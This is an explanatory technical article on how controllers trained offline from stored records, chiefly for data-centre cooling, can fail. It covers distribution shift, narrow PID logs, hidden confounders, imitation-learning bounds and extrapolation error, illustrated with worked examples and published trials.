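# Safety risks of controllers that learn from stored histories: simulated, outdated and unrepresentative data

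## How a controller acts from a stored record

A controller is a device or program that measures a system's condition at regular intervals and sets its inputs. Examples include a thermostat and the software that runs an office building's chillers. Most industrial controllers follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. A newer kind works from a *record*, a stored set of past episodes in which a person or program operated the system or a simulation of it. It learns from those episodes, or consults them as it runs, and picks the actions that seem to have worked.

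Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that maximize reward over time. When the controller learns only from an existing record, with no further trials on the system, researchers call this offline reinforcement learning ("batch" in older papers). The safety problem arises because the controller acts in an environment that differs, slightly or greatly, from the one the record describes. Where the two differ, the controller can take a harmful action that its evidence appears to support.

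### The server hall

Data-centre cooling is a good running example because engineers have tried nearly every variant of the idea on real equipment. Cooling takes roughly 30 to 40% of the energy in a typical data centre, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a controller that ran the cooling units at a large commercial site. In one of the site's halls, rows of server racks stand between two machine rooms, each with five or six cooling units that blow chilled air into the "cold aisles" in front of the racks. The controller must keep those aisles below a temperature limit while using as little electricity as it can.

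The *state* is the list of measurements that describes the hall at one moment. It covers the temperatures and humidity in the aisles, the condition of each cooling unit, and the power that the servers draw. Zhan and colleagues use about 80 measurements, updated every two to five minutes. The controller has no influence over some of them, such as server power. The *action* is what the controller sets. Each cooling unit has a fan speed and a water-valve opening, so in a hall with 11 units the controller chooses 22 settings at every step.

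After each step, the controller receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the result. In this hall, the reward falls with the cube of each fan's speed because fan power grows that way, so a fan at half speed draws an eighth of its full power. The reward also falls as the cold aisles warm. For each sensor, the penalty is a constant times ln(1 + eˣ), where x is the number of degrees above the limit. Without the constant, the penalty is 0.007 at five degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and about 5 at five degrees above. The formula penalizes heat but does not forbid it, so the controller can accept warmer aisles to save electricity.

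A *transition* is one entry in the record: a state, the action taken in it, the reward, and the next state. For example, if the cold aisle is at 24 °C, the controller lowers the fans from 60% to 50% of full speed, and the aisle is at 24.6 °C five minutes later, those facts and the reward make up one transition. The *dynamics* are the rule by which a state and an action lead to the next state. This rule is usually probabilistic, written T(s′ | s, a), because the same action in the same measured state can lead to different next states. A *policy*, π(a | s), is the rule a controller uses to choose its action in each state. The *logging policy* is the policy, human or automatic, that chose the actions in the record.

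Reward at a single step is a poor guide. Lowering the fans in the example cuts their power by 42% at once, while the heat arrives later. The quantity to maximise is instead the *discounted return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose slowing the fans gives a reward of −1 now and −4 in each of the next two steps, because the fans then have to run faster to make up for it, while leaving them alone gives −2 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the totals over three steps are −7.84 for slowing the fans and −5.42 for leaving them alone, so slowing them is worse overall even though its first penalty is half as large.

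A *value estimate*, usually written Q(s, a), is the controller's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. A controller with accurate values could act well by choosing the action with the highest value in its current state, but the hard part is getting accurate values from a record.

### Three routes from record to action

The most common route is to fit a value estimate, or a policy, to the record and then act from the fitted function. In the textbook version, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lay out in detail, a learning program goes through the transitions and moves each Q(s, a) towards

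r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

the reward in the record plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The second term is itself an estimate. An error in it therefore spreads backwards to every state from which the hall can reach s′.

Other designs avoid that dependence. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for two commercial cooling plants. The team trained neural networks to predict the average power use measured over a fixed period after each action, without discounting, partly because facility managers found a fixed horizon easier to understand. Every five minutes, the program generates about 100,000 permitted actions and predicts, for each one, the energy use and 24 quantities that must stay within limits. It discards any action predicted to breach a limit and usually takes the remaining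 action with the lowest predicted energy use. The team used the limits as a filter instead of penalizing breaches because it was very hard to get the people who ran the buildings to agree on penalty values.

The second route fits a model of the dynamics and plans with it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a version on real server floors in which the controller makes small random changes within safe bounds, fits a linear model of how fan speed and water flow affect the temperatures, and uses the model to compare possible sequences of settings. This is model-predictive control, a standard method in engineering. When planning several steps ahead, the controller starts each prediction from the previous predicted state, so an early error carries into the later predictions. Levine and colleagues note that some methods combine the first two routes by using a fitted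 model to produce synthetic transitions and then fitting values to those.

In the third route, the controller searches the record directly each time it has to choose an action. If a hall is at 25 °C under heavy load, the controller finds the most similar stored cases, compares what followed each action, and repeats the action with the best outcome. This needs no training stage, and a new entry can affect decisions as soon as it is added. The results depend heavily on how similarity is measured. With 80 sensor readings, no past state will match exactly, so somebody has to decide how much a difference of one degree counts relative to a difference of one kilowatt of load.

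### Three kinds of record

Operators have good reasons not to let a controller learn by trial and error on the data hall itself instead of from a record. Meta (2022) wrote that a single miscalculation at one of its live facilities could cause a loss of power. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) adds that trial and error can overheat servers until they shut down, and that it may take very long to converge when there are many states and actions. The difficulty is greater in medicine, where Levine and colleagues consider it out of the question to let a partly trained policy treat patients. That leaves the treatment histories of past patients as the material to learn from.

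Some controllers learn from a *simulated history*, a record that a simulator produces before deployment. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller for supply airflow trained on a physics model of the building's geometry, materials and equipment. Each run starts from a real past observation. The program tries various actions, the simulator predicts the next state and reward for each, and the best-scoring pairs of state and action become the policy's training data. Engineers can therefore include weather and loads that have never occurred at the building. In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%. The company has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, according to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). A simulated history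 can still depend on real data. The tropical study's simulator consisted partly of prediction models fitted to measurements from the test site, so gaps in the measurements could pass into the simulation.

A *fixed log* is a record of real operation that stops growing before learning starts. Zhan and colleagues used one because they distrust simulators. Airflow in a server room is hard to model, calibration is laborious, and they judge that policies trained in simulation hardly ever work on a real site. Meta's results count against the strong form of that claim, though Meta was simulating buildings it had designed and reports its own figures. A log reflects the real physics, but its weakness is *coverage*, the extent to which it contains the states the new policy will meet and the actions it will choose. The data in this log came from conventional controllers, which run conservatively, so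 it showed a narrow range of behaviour. To compensate, the researchers built a physical symmetry into their dynamics model. Over 2,000 hours of tests in the production data centre, they report cooling-energy savings of 14 to 21% and no breach of a safety limit.

Luo and colleagues used a *growing record*, to which the controller's own new episodes are continually added, and retrained the controller every day on the data up to that day. The record grew slowly. With five-minute steps, it gained around 300 transitions a day, or some 10,000 a month, while the facility manager expected the new controller to match the existing rule-based controller within weeks. Even so, in three-month trials where the two controllers ran on alternate days, the new one used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

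These numbers are encouraging, but there are few of them. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. A few months of data from a handful of sites also provide little evidence about rare events, where a mismatch between the record and the data hall would do the most damage.

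### What distribution shift means

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the mix of situations and outcomes in the record and the mix that the controller meets in operation. The probability of a whole episode, in the form that Levine and colleagues give, shows where such a difference can enter:

P(episode) = d(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The first factor, d, is the distribution of starting states. After that the policy and the dynamics alternate. An operator can therefore ask three things about the hall:

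- Do the same states occur? A log from a mild year contains few afternoons at 38 °C, and a new customer's servers may draw more power than anything in the record.
- Does the controller take the same actions? The old controller never ran the fans below 60%, say, and the new policy wants 45%. Value estimates for such actions can be badly wrong, which is known as extrapolation error.
- Do the actions still do the same thing? If the filters have clogged since the record was made, 60% fan speed moves less air, and an old transition describes a hall that no longer exists.

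The literature uses the term "distributional shift" inconsistently. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve it for changes in one of five mechanisms behind the data, which are the starting states, the way sensors report the state, the way hardware carries out the policy, the dynamics, and the reward. Under this definition, a new policy that reaches conditions the log barely covers does not qualify, because the hall itself has not changed. Levine and colleagues do count this case. For safety, the broader usage seems better, since a server can overheat in either case. The narrower usage helps with diagnosis, because more data from the old hall can fill a gap in coverage but cannot correct a record whose dynamics have changed. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to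 Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction between an environment that the data left partly unidentified and one that changed after the data were collected.

Engineers rely on claims of robustness, so it matters how the different kinds of change are named. In the experiments Wibowo and colleagues ran and the benchmarks they examined, the ranking of methods depended on which mechanism changed, and no method ranked best for every mechanism. None of the studies they mapped tested changes in the sensors or in the hardware that executes the policy. A controller that performed well in tests with unusual weather may never have been tested with a recalibrated thermometer.

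### Why control is harder than prediction

When a program only forecasts the hall's temperature, its errors don't affect the hall, so tomorrow's inputs will still look much like those in the record. A controller that makes the same error acts on it and changes the hall. It sets the fans a little too low, the aisle warms to a temperature that the old operators never allowed, and the record has few or no transitions from there. The controller's next choice is then closer to a guess, and a bad guess takes the hall further from the conditions in the record.

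Better engineering cannot remove all of the mismatch, because some of it is intentional. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, because a policy must act differently from the logging policy to outperform it. This deliberately breaks the ordinary machine learning assumption that a system's future inputs come from the same distribution as its training data.

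A theorem from work on imitation learning limits how many mistakes a program can be expected to make when it learns only from a record. Suppose the record gives the correct action for every state in it, which is far more than a cooling log offers. The program learns to copy those actions and errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible upper bound on its expected number of mistakes is a constant plus H²ε. If the program can also gather states by running its own policy, and receives the correct actions for those too, the bound improves to a constant plus Hε. The extra factor of H arises because the program has a chance of about ε at each step of entering unfamiliar states, where it may keep erring for the rest of the episode.

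A day of five-minute decisions has 288 steps (H = 288). With one error in a thousand (ε = 0.001), Hε is about 0.3 mistakes a day and H²ε is about 83. These are worst-case figures, and results in real halls are often better. A mild error in fan speed may correct itself when the next reading comes in, and a wrong action does not necessarily overheat a server. But the calculation shows why a low error rate on the record is weak evidence of good control.

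This is also a reason to use a growing record, which collects the states that the controller itself reaches. However, the hall has to enter those states before they can be recorded. Luo and colleagues let their program explore only actions that it predicted would stay within the limits, with the building management system's safety checks as a backup. Those predictions came from the same networks whose errors the new data was supposed to correct.

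## Records that leave out the conditions that matter

A log can be a poor guide to the hall it came from even if every entry is correct. More entries don't help if they repeat the same conditions, as they mostly do in a well-run plant.

### Good control leaves a narrow log

Most cooling units run under a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a simple feedback loop that keeps adjusting a fan or valve to hold one measurement at a target. When the loop works, the temperature and the settings hardly change. The adjustments the loop does make follow the temperature so closely that a learning program may not be able to distinguish the effect of the fans from the hall's natural behaviour.

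Let x be the number of degrees above target and u the extra fan speed in percentage points. Suppose each extra point removes 0.1 degrees by the next step, and that the excess heat stays if nobody adds fan speed:

x′ = x − 0.1u

The old controller adds five points per degree, so u = 5x, and every entry in the log satisfies x′ = 0.5x. A program that fits a model to this log might find the true rule, or it might equally find one in which the hall sheds half its excess heat by itself and the fans do nothing. Both rules fit the log perfectly, and more entries from the same controller would not show which is true. A new controller that plans with the wrong rule will leave the fans alone to save electricity, and the hall will stay hot.

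Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, describe a real log with very little variety. It comes from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where the pumps of the main water loop run at fixed settings, delivering about 200 kg of water a second from November to April and 350 to 400 kg from May to October. According to their model, the plant pumps 2.9 times the flow it needs to stay thermally safe, so the savings lie at low flows, where the log has little data. High flow also coincides with summer, so a purely statistical model would struggle to separate the effect of the pumps from that of the season. Jadhav and Liu used a physics model instead because, they argue, physics extends better beyond past operation. It predicts an energy saving of 20.4% from reducing flow alone, but nobody has yet tried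 this on the pumps.

### Three hours of exploration against a week of ordinary data

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues measured how much a narrow log worsens control on a working Google server floor with many dozens of cooling units. Their controller uses the model-predictive control described earlier. Its linear model predicts temperatures and air pressures from the last five readings, taken 30 seconds apart, and from the settings of nearby units. The controller carries out only the first step of each plan and then plans again.

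The team had logs from the PID controllers but judged them too narrow for fitting the model. So for three hours they varied every fan and valve setting in a random walk, changing it by a random amount at each step, up to a fixed maximum. They used the old logs to choose a safe range for the settings.

They then compared this model with two others. One was fitted to a week of ordinary PID data, 56 times as much as the exploration produced. The other was fitted to three hours of data in which the controller always took the action that looked best on the data so far, with no deliberate exploration. The controller used each model to run the floor for about a day. The table gives the average cost of fan power and water, in the units of the controller's objective.

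| Entering water | Server load (share of maximum) | Exploration, 3 hours | PID data, 1 week | Best-looking actions, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 20.5 °C | up to 0.7 | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| above 20.5 °C | up to 0.7 | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| up to 20.5 °C | above 0.7 | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| above 20.5 °C | above 0.7 | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| all | all | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

The model from PID data cost 7% more overall than the one from exploration, and it missed its temperature and pressure targets more often. The PID controllers held the temperature of the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above that of the water entering it. Lazic and colleagues suggest that, much as in the fan example, the model may have learned that offset instead of the effect of the fans and valves. The third model did worst, costing 27% more than the first. Its data covered a wider range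 than the PID log, but the controller still chose every action based on its existing estimates.

Each model's results come from a single day, and the difference between the first two models depends on the analysis. The table covers only the moments when temperature and pressure were close to target, which make up 77 to 88% of the data. Without that restriction, the two models cost almost the same, 115.9 and 116.6. NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, published the peer reviews with it. One reviewer asked to what extent warmer water had affected the third run. Another took the paper to show that historical data might even harm control, but one day per model is too little to support that conclusion. All three controllers also stayed near their targets most of the time. The experiment is therefore evidence that a narrow log makes control less efficient and less accurate, but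 it provides little evidence about accidents.

The exploration-based controller scored 17.9% lower than the PID controllers themselves on the same objective, where lower is better, and Jadhav and Liu cite this figure as a cost reduction. The saving in money was smaller, at 6% with the old kind of temperature target and about 9% when the controller regulated the aisles directly. The PID controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the load was light.

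### Learning from the narrow log anyway

Zhan and colleagues did no exploration. They used data logged under PID control, covering 20 months in one server room (about 180,000 entries) and 15 months in another (about 140,000), and compensated for the narrow range of the data by adding knowledge from outside the logs.

Their dynamics model is a graph neural network, whose connections follow a map of which sensors are neighbours and which cooling units blow air towards them. The program therefore doesn't have to learn from the data that a fan at one end of the room has little effect on the other end. A pair of models applies the physical symmetry mentioned earlier. One predicts how the state changes going forward, and the other predicts the change going back from the next state. Training penalizes any disagreement between the two.

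Training rewards the policy for choosing actions with high value estimates, but penalizes it in proportion to the squared distance between its action and the logged one, which guards against overvaluing untried actions. It also penalizes the policy if the forward and backward models give inconsistent results for the proposed action. In operation, the software averages each new setting with the previous four before sending it to the fans.

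The team could compare methods more freely on a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. There, two other learning methods used less energy but let the cold aisle exceed its temperature limit. Removing the symmetry from the team's own method made it less efficient. So the log alone was probably not enough, although these runs lasted only six hours at each level of load.

The production trial is more impressive, but it has limits. The data centre's operator first let the new policy control four units per room, then six, then all of them. In the first two stages, PID controllers ran the remaining units and could compensate for a bad setting. In the paper's main comparison, the new policy controlled every unit for 24 hours in one room and about 55 hours in the other. The 21% saving comes from comparing the 24-hour run, in November, with PID control in May. The team chose periods with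 similar server loads, but other conditions may have differed. A two-week run on four units in June, followed by two weeks of PID control, also favoured the new policy at every load.

The percentages are the air-cooling units' electricity use relative to the servers', and leave out the chillers and pumps. The omission matters because the policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves wider, which could shift work to the water side. Two short before-and-after checks showed no noticeable change on the water side.

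The trial recorded no safety breaches in 2,000 hours. If every hour carries the same independent risk, that result is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 3 breaches per 2,000 hours, or about 13 a year. The trial shows that an offline-trained controller can run a real hall in ordinary conditions, but it gives much weaker evidence about how one would handle a failed cooling unit on the hottest day of the year.

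### Failures that never reach the record

Missing failures are harder to notice in a log than a narrow range of settings, which is visible when the log is plotted. A fault that occurs once in five years on average has about a 72% chance of not appearing in a 20-month log. If it does appear, the log holds one example of it, with one response. An hour of near-failure would fill 12 of the 180,000 entries in the larger of the two logs Zhan and colleagues used, and a model could get all 12 badly wrong with hardly any effect on its average error.

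Operators or automatic trips also step in before the servers overheat, so the log records a warm aisle followed by a recovery. A controller cannot learn from this log what would have happened if they had stepped in later.

Cleaning the data can also remove conditions that matter. From Frontier's log for 2023, Jadhav and Liu removed sensor anomalies, maintenance shutdowns and readings they considered physically inconsistent, including any total flow below 30 kg a second. They kept 47,186 entries. A full year of ten-minute readings would have 52,560, so about a tenth of the year is missing. This filtering is sensible for a model of steady operation, but a reading of almost no flow can come from a stopped pump as well as a broken sensor, and a controller that will be running when a pump stops needs data from stopped pumps. Lazic and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they replaced the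 readings from groups of neighbouring sensors with their median. This prevents one faulty sensor from misleading the controller, but it may also hide a single rack that really is overheating.

Their system handles uneventful data more helpfully. Once in control, it updates its model only with entries it predicted with an error of more than two standard deviations, so that hours of steady running don't swamp the unusual ones. This helps only if unusual events occur. The authors note that a system in long use might have to explore again to cover rare conditions, but they did not try this.

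### When the operators saw what the log omits

A log can mislead even when it contains many examples of both actions, if the people who chose the actions were reacting to something nobody recorded. Statisticians call this a hidden confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data.

Take 1,000 hours of operation in which a compressor is failing for 100. The log has no column for the compressor's condition, but the operators know about it, and they boost the fans in exactly those 100 hours. The hall overheats in 30 of them. Without the boost it would have overheated in 90. In the other 900 hours nobody boosts, and the hall overheats in 10. The log contains only this:

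| Fans | Hours | Hours with overheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Not boosted | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

Boosting prevented 60 overheatings, but in the log it looks 27 times as dangerous as leaving the fans alone. A controller that learns from this log to stop boosting still has 10 overheatings in the healthy hours but has 90 in the failing ones, which raises the total from 40 to 100.

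The mistake is one of weighting. Write c for the compressor's condition. The rate in the log for an action a is

P(overheat | a) = Σ P(overheat | a, c) · P(c | a),

summed over the possible conditions, while the rate that would follow from always taking that action is

Σ P(overheat | a, c) · P(c).

The two agree if the action and the condition are independent in the log. Here they are tightly linked. All the unboosted hours are healthy, so the logged risk of not boosting is 1.1%. A policy of never boosting would also apply in the failing hours, which make up a tenth of the total, so its risk is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1.1% = 10%. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that a policy's risk generally cannot be determined from the recorded variables without further causal assumptions or outside information.

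To see why, imagine another plant that produces exactly the same table but whose compressor is always healthy. Its operators boost in 100 hours for no particular reason, and boosting itself causes overheating 30% of the time, perhaps by drawing exhaust air back into the cold aisles. A controller there should stop boosting, which would cut overheating from 40 hours to about 11. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves a general result of this kind, showing that systems with different hidden variables can produce identical data when the logging policies adapt to those variables.

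Adding a column for the compressor would only partly help. The log would show that the hall overheats in 30% of failing hours with a boost, but it would still lack the 90% figure for failing hours without one, because the operators always boosted the fans in those hours. The controller could at least detect that the log contains no evidence for changing the operators' practice.

Longer logs don't solve the problem either. In the experiments of *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020), extra logged samples helped the learner pick the better action when their bias was small, but the offline estimates misled it when the bias was larger. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) reports that if a hidden variable can affect every decision in an episode, even slight confounding can bias the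 estimated performance of a new policy by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An error factor of 1.05 per decision, for instance, compounds to a factor of more than 11 over 50 decisions. The same paper points out that researchers usually assume there is no such variable, often without saying so.

Whether the assumption is realistic depends on who or what chose the logged actions. An automatic controller reacts only to its inputs, so if the log stores all of them, its choices cannot introduce hidden confounding. In a data hall, manual overrides are the main worry. The risk is much greater in medicine. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) observes that healthcare databases often lack parts of a patient's history and notes on severity, which affects any attempt to learn sepsis treatment from hospital records.

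Engineers can reduce this problem if they can measure a stand-in for the hidden variable, such as vibration or motor current for a compressor. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports simulated tests in which policies that used such a stand-in earned about 65% more reward than policies that ignored it, even when the stand-in was slightly noisy. The tests assume that the stand-in tracks the hidden variable and remains available in operation. Random exploration, as on the Google floor, is more dependable because it makes the choice of action independent of the hidden condition, but few operators would agree to random fan speeds while a compressor is failing.

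Without new measurements, the designer can only be cautious. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) describes a method that estimates how uncertain hidden confounding makes its conclusions and favours policies less exposed to that uncertainty. *Causal Machine Learning* describes another method, which minimizes how much worse a candidate policy could be than a baseline, such as the operators' own practice, under a limited amount of confounding. The designer has to choose that limit with little evidence from the log. In the compressor example, the link between condition and action is perfect, so boosting would still look harmful under a modest limit.

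### Why copying the operators drifts

Hidden confounding is still a problem if the controller copies the operators instead of estimating the value of actions. Without data on the compressor's condition, the copy could at best boost in a random tenth of all hours. It would boost in about 10 of the 100 failing hours, and the hall would overheat in roughly 94 hours instead of 40.

Suppose, though, that the log contains everything the operators saw. An early error can still take the copy into states the expert never visited, which is the problem behind the H²ε bound given earlier. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that classical bound in terms of cost. If ε is again the copy's error rate on the states that the expert visits, and each of the H steps in an episode costs between 0 and 1, then

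cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + H²ε.

The bound holds only if ε is the error on new states from the expert's own operation, not just on the training examples. It holds whether or not the system can recover from a mistake, so it can be very pessimistic. It is still tight, in that the extra cost does grow with the square of the length for some tasks.

The remedy is to collect the expert's corrections in the states that the trained policy reaches. The paper's algorithm, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), first trains a policy on the expert's episodes. That policy then operates the system, the expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and the algorithm trains again on all the data collected so far. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with useless states.

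With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of about uHε plus a constant, where ε is now the error over the states that the learners visited. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the hall runs slightly warm for five minutes, an expert can correct the temperature within a few readings, so u is small. If the servers have shut down, u may be as large as H, which would make the extra cost about H²ε plus a constant again.

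Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, where a kart can fall off a track that floats in space. When the program only copied a human driver, more laps of demonstration did not improve it, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger added about 1,000 examples per round, one lap's worth, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell. In Super Mario Bros., the program that only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting free. In a handwriting task, where each prediction only slightly affects the next input, the gain was much smaller, from 83.6% to 85.5% of characters correct.

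Later theory has narrowed the claim. For a problem with S states and N expert episodes of H steps each, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that simply copying a deterministic expert gives an error proportional to SH²/N, and that in the worst case no method can improve on this by querying the expert. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) shows that DAgger does help when, again, the expert can recover from a mistake with limited loss of reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that experiments favouring DAgger usually don't isolate the effect of the training loss, so some of the reported benefit may be unrelated to episode length.

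The owner of a live data hall also wants to avoid letting a half-trained policy operate the system. One alternative is to disturb the expert slightly while recording, so that the log contains recoveries from small errors. Another uses only the existing data. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers logs whose actions are correct but whose mix of states is distorted, for instance because cameras in different rooms record at different rates. Its method trains the copy to do well on the most difficult mix of states that some policy could produce, within a set distance of the log's own mix. The method outperformed earlier ones in the paper's tests, but it can only give more weight to states already in the log.

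In data-centre cooling, the expert can be the old PID program, which can easily calculate a control action for almost any state. A perfect copy would save no power, so copying is more useful as a starting point. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a controller that first imitated existing control, then learned for itself, and had its proposed actions corrected before they took effect. It had far fewer temperature violations than a controller that relied on penalties in the reward, and still saved substantial power.

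## Choosing actions the record never tried

To improve on the old controller, a new one has to sometimes choose actions that differ from those in the log. It then relies on value estimates with little or no evidence behind them. The usual way of learning values makes this worse, because it favours actions whose estimates are too high.

### A two-step example

The learning program described earlier moves each value estimate towards the target

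r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the log, but the maximum covers every action the hardware permits in s′, including actions nobody took there. The program uses whatever number its fitted function gives for those actions.

Suppose a hall sometimes reaches a hot state, where operators have run the fans high, for a reward of −3, or medium, for −2, but never low. A straight line through the two recorded points gives −1 for low, but the servers would actually overheat and shut down, for a reward of −100. The episode ends after any of the three fan settings. One step earlier, an action with a reward of −1 leads into the hot state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

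| | Fans in the hot state | Return from the earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| The program's estimate | low, valued at −1 | −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 |
| What that policy really earns | low, worth −100 | −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91 |
| The best recorded action | medium, worth −2 | −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8 |

The estimate for the earlier state is wrong by 89.1, even if the log holds thousands of accurate entries for the step between the two states. The error can also change what the controller does in the earlier state. Suppose it could cool the hall in advance, for a total of −2.5. That is better than −2.8 but looks worse than −1.9, so the controller lets the hall heat up and enters the state where its estimates are worst.

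Discounting shrinks the error only slowly as it spreads back to earlier states. Ten steps before the hot state, an error of 99 is still about 35 if γ is 0.9, and about 90 if γ is 0.99.

The straight line happened to overestimate, but choosing the action with the highest estimate favors overestimates even when errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. If ten untried actions are each truly worth −5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low, the chance that at least one looks like −1 is 99.9%. The program will therefore almost always choose an untried action over the recorded −2. A hall with 22 fan and valve settings has far more than ten untried combinations.

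A controller that learns by trial and error corrects such mistakes by trying the action. It runs the fans low, gets −100 and lowers its estimate. A controller that learns from a fixed log cannot try the action during training, so its estimate stays at −1 until it goes into service.

### The learner that failed on identical data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave extrapolation error its name and measured its effect. Their main test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The algorithm was DDPG, which trains one neural network to estimate values and another to choose actions that the first network rates highly. One DDPG agent collected the data, and a second, the learner, trained on it without ever controlling the robot. The team tried three datasets of a million steps each:

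- *Final buffer*: everything the collecting agent did during its own training, with heavy random noise added to its actions so that the data covered many states and actions.
- *Concurrent*: the collecting agent and the learner trained side by side, both on the transitions that the collecting agent was producing.
- *Imitation*: an agent that had already finished training collected all the data, acting as an expert.

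The learner did much worse than the collecting agent on all three. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the two agents ran the same algorithm on identical data and the learner still fell far behind in every trial. The learner probably fell behind because only the collecting agent could test its own mistakes. When the collecting agent overvalued an action, it tried the action and the poor result went into the data. The learner overvalued other actions that nobody tried, so it had no data to correct those estimates.

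Expert data didn't help either. The learner soon switched to actions the expert never took, because it estimated their value to be higher, and it failed to learn the task. Its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit on all three datasets, while those of the agent that collected the data stayed stable in the concurrent test.

Overestimating untried actions can push value estimates far above the true value. If a task pays 1 per step forever and γ = 0.9, the true value is 10. Suppose the network's estimate for some untried action is always 20% higher than for the recorded one. Each update then sets the recorded action's value to 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 × Q, or 1 + 1.08Q, where Q is its previous estimate. Starting from zero, the estimate passes 570 after 50 updates and keeps growing.

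For a problem with a finite number of states and actions, Fujimoto and colleagues give an exact equation for the error. Let p be the true probability of each next state and p̂ its frequency in the log. Let Q̂ be the value of a policy π calculated from the log, and let ε be its true value minus Q̂. Then

ε(s, a) = Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)] · [r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q̂(s′, a′)] + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) ε(s′, a′),

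with the sums running over next states s′ and next actions a′. The first part is new error, which arises because the log misrepresents where the action leads. The rest is error passed back from later states. If an action has no entries, the equation treats it as leading to an artificial final state whose reward is the program's initial guess. For low fans in the hot hall, that gives a new error of −100 − (−1) = −99. One step earlier the log is accurate, so the only error is the inherited 0.9 × (−99) = −89.1, which is the gap between −91 and −1.9 in the table.

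### Keeping to recorded actions

The equation suggests a remedy. If the policy goes only where p̂ equals p, the new error is zero at every step and there is nothing to pass back. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore restrict the maximum in the target to actions that the log contains for the next state:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over those a′ for which (s′, a′) is in the log.

In the example, the maximum now covers only high and medium. The earlier state gets its correct value of −2.8, and the controller cools the hall in advance if it can.

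They prove that this works when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning an action in a given state always has the same result. A policy's calculated value is then correct for every reward function if and only if the policy takes only recorded actions. The restricted program also finds the best such policy, which is at least as good as the logging policy from any recorded state. The proof assumes standard conditions on step sizes and sampling. It also assumes that the log includes an action from every state it reaches, except where an episode ends.

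Real halls are not deterministic, so a single log entry is weak evidence. Suppose low fans in the hot state cause a shutdown one time in ten and otherwise earn −1, for a true value of −10.9. An operator who tried them once would have a 90% chance of seeing no problem. If no shutdown occurred, the log would contain a single entry with a reward of −1, and the restricted program would choose low fans.

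No state recurs exactly in a real hall, so "recorded in this state" also can't be taken literally. The practical version, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a second network to produce actions resembling those in the log for a given state. It generates several candidates, adjusts each slightly, and takes the one with the highest value estimate. The method reduces to imitation with one candidate and no adjustment, and to ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and adjustments. In the paper's tests, BCQ was the only method that on every task matched or beat the policy that collected the data. One task used demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random, and another used pure expert data, on which plain copying did best.

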